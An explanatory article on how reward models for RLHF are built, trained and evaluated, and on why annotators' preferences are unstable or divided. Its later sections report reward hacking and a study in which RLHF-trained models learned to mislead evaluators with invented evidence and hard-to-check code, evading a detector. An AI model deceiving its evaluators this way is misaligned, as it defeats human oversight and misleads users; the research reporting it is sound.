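# Reward models for aligning language models: why human preferences are hard to capture and how reward models are evaluated

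## What a reward model is and what it is used for

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which is an estimate of how good people would find the response. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT use these scores mostly during training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of writing. It can then continue a text plausibly, but the result may not be truthful or helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to make the model's answers more truthful and helpful. People called annotators compare responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns from the reward model's scores.

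### Why comparisons replace a formula

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that rises when the system does better. In a board game, the rules supply it. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing as a similar sequence of moves. The state is the text so far, and a move is the choice of the next token, which is then added to the end of the text. Starting from "The color of the sky", a model picks "is" and then "blue". Every part of this process is known exactly except the reward, because no rule measures the quality of the finished answer.

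Researchers have tried formulas, usually ROUGE in the case of summaries. ROUGE measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person, so a good summary in different words scores badly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested how often ROUGE favoured the summary that annotators preferred. It did so about 57% of the time on pairs from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from better models trained with human feedback. On the latter pairs, the paper's learned reward models agreed with annotators 62% of the time, which is higher than ROUGE but still not high.

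The alternative relies on people's ability to recognise things they often can't define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Writing the goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings is very hard, and with a simple approximation the robot may satisfy the function without scrambling the egg well. But a person with no technical training can look in the pan and judge how well the egg is scrambled.

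That judgement could be a mark out of ten. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained marks, and that comparisons were almost as useful as marks in tests on synthetic tasks. Two annotators can agree that one answer is better than another without agreeing on what a 7 means. However, a comparison alone doesn't record how much better the winner was or whether either answer was good.

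### From prompts to a scoring model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process that later work has largely followed. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the predecessor to ChatGPT. The team first collected prompts, most of them from customers trying out earlier models through a web interface. They took at most 200 from any one user and never split a user's prompts between the training and test data. Contractors then wrote good answers, and the team finetuned GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.

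The resulting model supplied most of the responses for comparison. For each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Ranking saves labour because the annotator reads the prompt only once. About 40 contractors worked on the project, and the comparison data covered 33,000 training prompts.

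A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. A language model's last layer normally turns the network's internal representation of the text into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ouyang and colleagues removed that layer and had the network output a single number instead. The rest of the network keeps what it learned about language, which it needs to score text. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, both to save computing power and because training a reward model of 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

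The 36 pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch prevented the overfitting and took less computation, since the network had to process each of the nine responses only once.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the training loss

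Annotators supply choices and the network outputs scores, so fitting needs an assumption that connects them. Nearly all of the early work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams from their results. For a prompt x and responses A and B, with r standing for the score, it gives

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

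where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

Training adjusts the network so that the choices annotators actually made become as probable as possible. For one preference pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

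loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The gradient on the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response the annotator did not choose, so it is nearly three times as large when the label is B (0.73 against 0.27). If the scores differed by 3, the model would predict A 95% of the time, and the loss for a label of B would be 3.05.

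If annotators choose A in 73% of cases, a score gap of 1 minimises the average loss. The gap therefore corresponds to a predicted share of votes. It measures how much better A is only to the extent that larger differences in quality produce larger majorities.

Adding 100 to both scores makes them 102 and 101. The difference is still 1, so the prediction and the loss don't change. The same holds for any constant, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove that two reward functions that differ only by such a prompt-dependent amount imply the same preferences and the same best policy under the training objective described below. The scores therefore have no absolute zero, and developers pick one by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0,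 and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the reference summaries. A score of −0.5 after that shift doesn't mean that a response is bad. The loss also gives no direct reason to trust a comparison between scores on different prompts, such as a 2 on one and a 1.5 on another.

Fitted this way, the InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose comparisons they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other annotators. In the summarisation work, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8.

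### Training a policy on the scores

The best-known use of a reward model is as the reward in reinforcement learning. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. For years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. Pursuing the score alone is risky, because the reward model learned from a limited range of responses and a policy can drift to places where its scores mean little. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance:

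maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is a response from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the supervised model that training started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a response is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy, its log ratio is 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers its score by 0.3.

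Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on, and it makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a single type of answer. If the penalty is too weak, scores can keep rising while the responses get worse, which is known as overoptimisation. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because annotators judged the style of a continuation and the penalty was meant to keep it coherent. They also found that runs with the same β could end up at quite different KL divergences from the starting model, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL.

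In theory, the objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A smaller β gives the reward more influence. When one response scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for a β of 1 and about 22,000 for a β of 0.1.

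### Choosing among responses and filtering data

Best-of-N sampling uses the same scores with no training. The developer draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that scores highest. This too changes the distribution of answers, and there is a neat formula for how much:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula comes from ranking every response the policy might give by score and letting u be the fraction that falls below a given response. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, the density of u is N·u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. With N = 16, the result is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. With N = 256, it is 4.55 nats, so drawing sixteen times as many samples adds less than three nats.

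*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound on the true KL. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the most best-of-N sampling can do is always pick the better one. The true KL therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the N samples, which is generally true of long free-form answers. The paper also proved that, when the reward itself is the judge, the selected response beats a fresh sample from the reference policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% for N = 16.

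Generating sixteen answers to deliver one takes a lot of compute. A developer can instead do this once, collect the highest-scoring answers and finetune the model on them, as Beirami and colleagues note the makers of Llama 2 did. The reward model then filters training data. Ouyang and colleagues used their reward model to choose between versions of their supervised model. They also used it to choose the opening text for GPT-3's prompts. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best text, and they used the one with the higher reward-model score. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a reward model to help choose examples for finetuning software-writing agents, and so encourage good working habits that a pass-or-fail test misses. Since scores have no fixed zero, ranking several responses to one prompt is safer than applying a single cut-off to a whole dataset.

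### Direct preference optimisation

The exact solution above also offers a way to skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy, so that r(x, y) equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is impractical to compute, but it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, leaving the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, minimises this loss on the preference pairs, which raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones without sampling from the policy during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and is affected by any flaws in the labels. In its basic form it also learns from a fixed set of responses, whereas reinforcement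 learning scores new ones as the policy changes. Developers still use DPO. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), on a model from NVIDIA, describes an initial preference stage with DPO as one part of the loss, although the labels there came from checking whether answers were correct.

### Early history

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used reward models to train agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games, not language. Contractors watched pairs of video clips of an agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. The team trained the reward model on these choices while training the agent on the reward model's output. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. To allow for carelessness, the team assumed that contractors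 answered at random 10% of the time.

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, with annotators picking the best of four texts. For continuing a passage in a given style, 5,000 such choices produced a model whose text people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 choices, the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some annotators seem to have checked for it as a quick way to judge accuracy.

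In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues supervised annotators more closely and used larger models. They trained the models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the approach from summarization to the range of tasks customers requested. Annotators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons.

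### Learned rewards beside automatic checks

Some answers can be scored without a reward model. A program can compare the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains on such checks, has become the preferred method for training reasoning, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a program returns the same score every time with very little computation, while a learned reward model is an approximation whose errors a policy can exploit. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it trained its R1 model to reason. Its stated reason, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), was the risk of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without giving a good answer.

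Learned rewards remain in use for open-ended requests. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a typical order of training: reinforcement learning on many kinds of checkable task, then a stage for software engineering, then RLHF to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training separate experts for areas such as mathematics, code and human preference, then merging them. The division between checkable and open-ended tasks is less clear in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which lists chat and safety alongside mathematics and code in a single stage labelled RLVR.

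In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of how much the learned reward adds, using a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Every run used 5,000 prompts and the same PPO settings, with no KL penalty. Only the source of the prompts and the source of the reward varied. MATH500 and AIME are sets of competition problems. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's open-ended answers to a baseline's, with a correction for length.

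| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 (%) | AIME (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 |
| Web questions, many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 |

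The choice of reward hardly mattered for mathematics, apart from a small advantage for the answer check on the hardest problems. It had a much larger effect on conversation, especially when the prompts allowed answers to differ in more than their final line. However, the judge was another language model, which may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. Length and formatting don't seem to explain the gap, since on a second benchmark that discounts both, the chat-trained model still led the mathematics-trained one by 77.0 to 62.8.

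A third approach, increasingly common, falls between the two kinds of reward: a model grades each response against a written list of criteria, or rubric. By November 2026, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) described training on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks as a standard stage. Learned rewards have also changed form. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) favours a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it scores, on the grounds that these models generalise better than Bradley–Terry scorers and so lower the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes the same approach, and its RLHF stage uses data that include part of a public collection of 140,000 human preference judgements.

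## Whether annotators' answers record a preference

The training loss for a reward model always treats the response the annotator picked as the better one. This makes sense only if the annotator had a preference and the question brought it out. But an annotator may have no view and pick almost at random, or may miss an error that would have changed the choice. These problems can arise with a single annotator, so they don't depend on differences between people.

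### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask annotators which of two responses is better. If they have to choose, they pick a winner even when the responses are equally good, and the label looks the same as one that reflects a strong preference. Allowing the answer "about the same" avoids this, but the standard Bradley–Terry loss can't represent ties, so developers must drop those pairs or change the loss. A scale from "slightly better" to "much better" records the strength of a preference, but the standard loss ignores that too. Rating each response separately, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, shows whether either one is good, but the ratings are coarse, so an annotator may give two responses a 6 and still prefer one when comparing them side by side.

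*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and choices rank responses in the same order. People rated single responses from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of the same responses, with "equal" allowed. The ratings were then converted into choices, so that a response rated 5 counted as preferred over one rated 4. The table shows the results as percentages of the 500 pairs.

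| Order implied by the ratings | Chose response 1 | Chose response 2 | Chose "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 higher | 13.1 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Response 2 higher | 6.4 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Equal | 12.4 | 15.1 | 13.3 |

Ratings and direct comparisons matched on only 40.6% of pairs. Most of the mismatches were a tie in one format and a preference in the other. The two formats produced opposite winners on 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs on which both produced a winner. In one such pair, the people comparing the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but the denser one was rated lower for not following the instructions.

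Some of this may be because different people answered, not because the format changed. In the same study, one annotator's choice agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Scoring the table the same way gives about 63% agreement between the two formats. Changing the format therefore altered the order about as much as changing the annotator did, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

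The format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, with GPT-3.5 supplying both sets of labels, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively.

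### Whether people repeat their answers

A direct test of stability is to ask the same person the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this on a small scale. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they favoured the same response in 51 (68%). The figure was 74% for pairs first rated "much better" and 59% for those rated "slightly better", but with so few pairs that difference could easily be chance. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

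A repeat rate of 68% limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose a person has a settled preference on every pair and reports it with probability p, independently each time. Leaving ties aside, the person's two answers to the same pair agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. A reward model that predicted every settled preference correctly would match only 80% of the labels. If OpenAI's contractors were about this consistent, the 72.4% accuracy of the InstructGPT reward models was about 8 percentage points below the limit.

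The evidence on moral choices is better. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. On average, people departed from their own usual choice about 6% of the time on the easiest pairs and 20% on the hardest. At 20%, two answers drawn at random from the same person would differ up to 32% of the time, the same rate of change as in the chatbot study.

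Carelessness doesn't fully explain these changes. People's answers were less stable when the patients were closely matched by their own standards, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer to answer. Some participants gradually relied more on the feature they considered most important. This could be because they were getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or because they were still working out what they thought, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

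People can also be consistent in their own answers while disagreeing with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Their agreement with one another was limited, but they gave much the same scores when they later saw a pair again in reverse order. Judging similarity isn't the same as having a preference, but the result suggests that disagreement between annotators doesn't always mean individuals are unsure.

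### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators' answers often don't reflect a genuine preference. They draw on survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. This is why a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" can lead to different decisions.

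The paper sorts answers into four kinds. The examples below come from PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In each example, one person scored the same reply from the same model more than once. The last column shows how the researchers classified 44 such cases.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
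| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot, which depends on what stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, in this case an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

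Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people are constructing preferences, fix the task or screen annotators where there are artifacts, and train on genuine preferences. Repeating questions won't catch every problem, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will answer consistently even if the developer meant emotionally supportive.

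To estimate how common inconsistency is, the researchers compared the ratings that the same person gave to similar prompts, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They used a language model to rewrite each of 5,692 requests at eleven levels, from benign to clearly harmful, and selected prompts mainly from the middle levels, where they expected people to disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in the set, so the 673 observations are many people's ratings of the same seven pairs. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan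 to maximise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

The paper also reports that inconsistency affects the final labels. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent annotators changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases.

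### How strong the evidence is

The headline rates include both real inconsistency and reasonable differences in scoring. Of the 136 PRISM cases, 135 involved identical prompts, but only 65 involved identical responses. So in more than half of the cases, the person was scoring two different responses and could have had good reason to prefer one.

The 44 cases in the table are stronger evidence, because the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. It is hard to think of a preference that would lead someone to give one greeting both a 10 and a 100. But the researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how often people score the same reply inconsistently. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers reasoned that a generic exchange gives people nothing to have a preference about, and then classified all 18 generic cases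 as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, which are the paper's main concern, while 26 were generic or factual.

In PluriHarms, the researchers expected different scores for four of the seven pairs of prompts. One pair asks how to gain the trust of children online, first for children under 12 and then for teenagers aged 14 to 16. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful. The three pairs they judged equivalent give a better estimate of inconsistency. For those pairs, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. Even this may overstate the inconsistency. Across all annotators, the request to override the boron controls scored 15 points higher on average than its partner. The wording may have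 swayed people, but they may also have thought that ignoring alarms sounded more like sabotage.

The 18.6% figure needs the most care. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, and divided that by the variation in random sets of the person's ratings. They didn't use repeated questions. A low ratio counts as consistent, so someone who rates every self-harm prompt as dangerous scores as more consistent than someone who separates mild prompts from serious ones, even though the dataset deliberately includes both.

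The researchers then simulated majority votes by groups of five. Votes from the more consistent half of the annotators gave a different verdict from votes drawn from all of them on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Votes from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to be their sum. Because so many of the prompts are borderline, votes from any half of the annotators would probably change some verdicts. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many.

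The paper leaves open whether filtering or reweighting annotators produces a better reward model. It makes a good case for checking whether annotators give the same answers when asked again, but it doesn't establish how much preference data fails to record a preference.

### Whether better noise models are enough

Statistical models can already discount unreliable answers by estimating how error-prone each annotator is and how difficult each pair is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could account for much of the inconsistency, but argue that they hide the difference between an answer with no preference behind it and one that depends on wording, which need different treatment. They add that in PluriHarms the inconsistency leans towards lower harm ratings, so it doesn't average out.

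A model can account for that lean by including a term for each annotator's leniency. The need for different treatments is harder to meet. If each person judges a pair once and the votes split evenly, we can't tell from those votes whether the voters have no views or firm and opposite ones.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested a richer noise model in training. For every annotator, they estimated the probability of each answer given the true preference. Since the true preferences are unknown, the method alternates between inferring them from the answers and updating these probabilities. They then trained policies with DPO, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed.

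The gains with DPO were mostly modest. On one dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, its win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Simply dropping the pairs on which annotators were least confident had mixed results. Gains were larger with SimPO, a variant of DPO that performed very badly on one dataset without the correction.

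The method also raised the share of pairs treated as ties from 12% to 29%, which suggests that many recorded preferences were between responses of similar quality. But it measures reliability largely by agreement with other people, so it can underrate an annotator with unusual but steady views and overrate one who carelessly picks the popular option. The experiment also trained policies directly, so it doesn't show whether a separate reward model would improve.

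Repeating questions would help separate unusual views from unstable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between repeats. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

### Errors that annotators miss

Annotators can answer consistently and still be wrong. They often work quickly and may miss a false statement or a bug that they would object to if they noticed it. Some overlook even obvious failures. For example, one PRISM participant gave a score of 91 to a reply that merely repeated the user's message. A reward model trained on such judgements learns to reward responses that look right, and a policy trained on its scores may get better at producing them without becoming more accurate.

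In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The correct answers came from readers with no time limit, so the experiment compares people's quick judgements with more considered ones. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

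The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

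People approved of the models' answers more often after training, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the reading task and 14.3 on programming, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. Evaluators also made more mistakes. With the reward model based on similar arguments, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. With the one based on public votes, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Collecting more judgements of this kind would not solve the problem, because the mistakes tend to be in the same direction.

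The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. Their programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people check for. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

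The models are small and old by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors. The programming result is less surprising given that the reward checked only two easy tests. The reading result for the reward model trained on public votes is more worrying, because such votes are an ordinary source of preference data and nobody had designed that reward model to encourage misleading answers.

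## Why annotators disagree with one another

Careful annotators who know what they want can still choose different responses to the same prompt. For example, one may want a quick answer and another a thorough one. If a developer trains on both choices, the reward model receives contradictory labels. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the label doesn't show that annotators disagreed. How much this matters depends on how often people disagree and what they disagree about.

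### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can mislead, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time: half the time with two equally popular options, and a quarter of the time with four. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators.

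The table gives early rates from Ziegler and colleagues (2019), Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022). The last column is calculated as if people picked every option equally often and never called a tie.

| Task | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four texts, 2019 | Researchers with one another | 60% | 0.47 |
| Most positive of four continuations, 2019 | Researchers with annotators | 38% | 0.17 |
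| Best of four summaries, 2019 | Researchers with annotators | 46% | 0.28 |
| Better of two summaries, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| Better of two summaries, 2020 | Researchers with annotators | 77% | 0.54 |
| InstructGPT responses, 2022 | Annotators who labelled the training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT responses, 2022 | A separate group of annotators | 77.3% | 0.55 |

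The researchers agreed with one another 60% of the time in 2019 and 73% in 2020, but these rates are almost the same after correcting for chance. The hired annotators' agreement with the researchers changed more. In the 2020 project, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the team gave annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback. Those annotators matched the researchers about as often as the researchers matched one another.

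Agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are to compare. The researchers in the 2020 project agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same policy, and about 80% of the time on the easiest. Some disagreement between people arises because individuals are inconsistent, as when some participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* answered differently three days later.

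Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. For example, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges agreed 84.3% of the time on how well the retrieved sources supported an answer. But 86% of answers got the same label, "fully supported", so judges labelling at random at that rate would have agreed about three-quarters of the time. Preference pairs mostly avoid this problem if the order of the responses is shuffled, since each position should then be chosen about equally often.

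### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed two more recent datasets in which several people judged every pair of responses. In MultiPref, annotators said whether one response was significantly better, slightly better or tied with the other. In HelpSteer2, they rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was significant.

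| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Annotators in total | 189 | About 1,000 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences both ways | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

These kappas weight each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two answers. On MultiPref's scale, the weight is 1 if one annotator rates a response "slightly better" and another rates the same response "significantly better", but 16 if they rate opposite responses "significantly better". The figures therefore aren't comparable with the kappas in the earlier table.

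The share of diverging pairs can overstate how common disagreement is. If four people each independently choose the more popular response 90% of the time, at least one will dissent on about 34% of pairs. Occasional slips could account for much of the 39%, but they explain less convincingly the 11% and 15% of pairs on which people had significant preferences in opposite directions.

The researchers read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes of the divergence into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

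| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Whether to give a gold or silver necklace, answered in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
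| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat explained with more or less physics | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | Whether to describe "acceptable" physical discipline for a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A garbled sum that one response calls impossible and the other tries to interpret | 4% | 4% |
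| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A number theory question answered with the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators comes from individual tastes, so developers are wrong to treat it as noise. They also find that standard reward models favour one response about as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree.

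The hand-coded sample is small for such a broad conclusion. The team built the categories from 100 pairs per dataset, and three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each to test whether they applied the categories consistently. Their agreement on the exact set of causes was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The paper doesn't state how many pairs the percentages rest on. If it was 100 per dataset, a figure of 20% has a margin of error of about ±8 points, and the gap between 14% and 24% for errors could be chance. The gap in refusals is too large to be chance. It probably reflects the prompts, since MultiPref includes some from a dataset of harmful requests.

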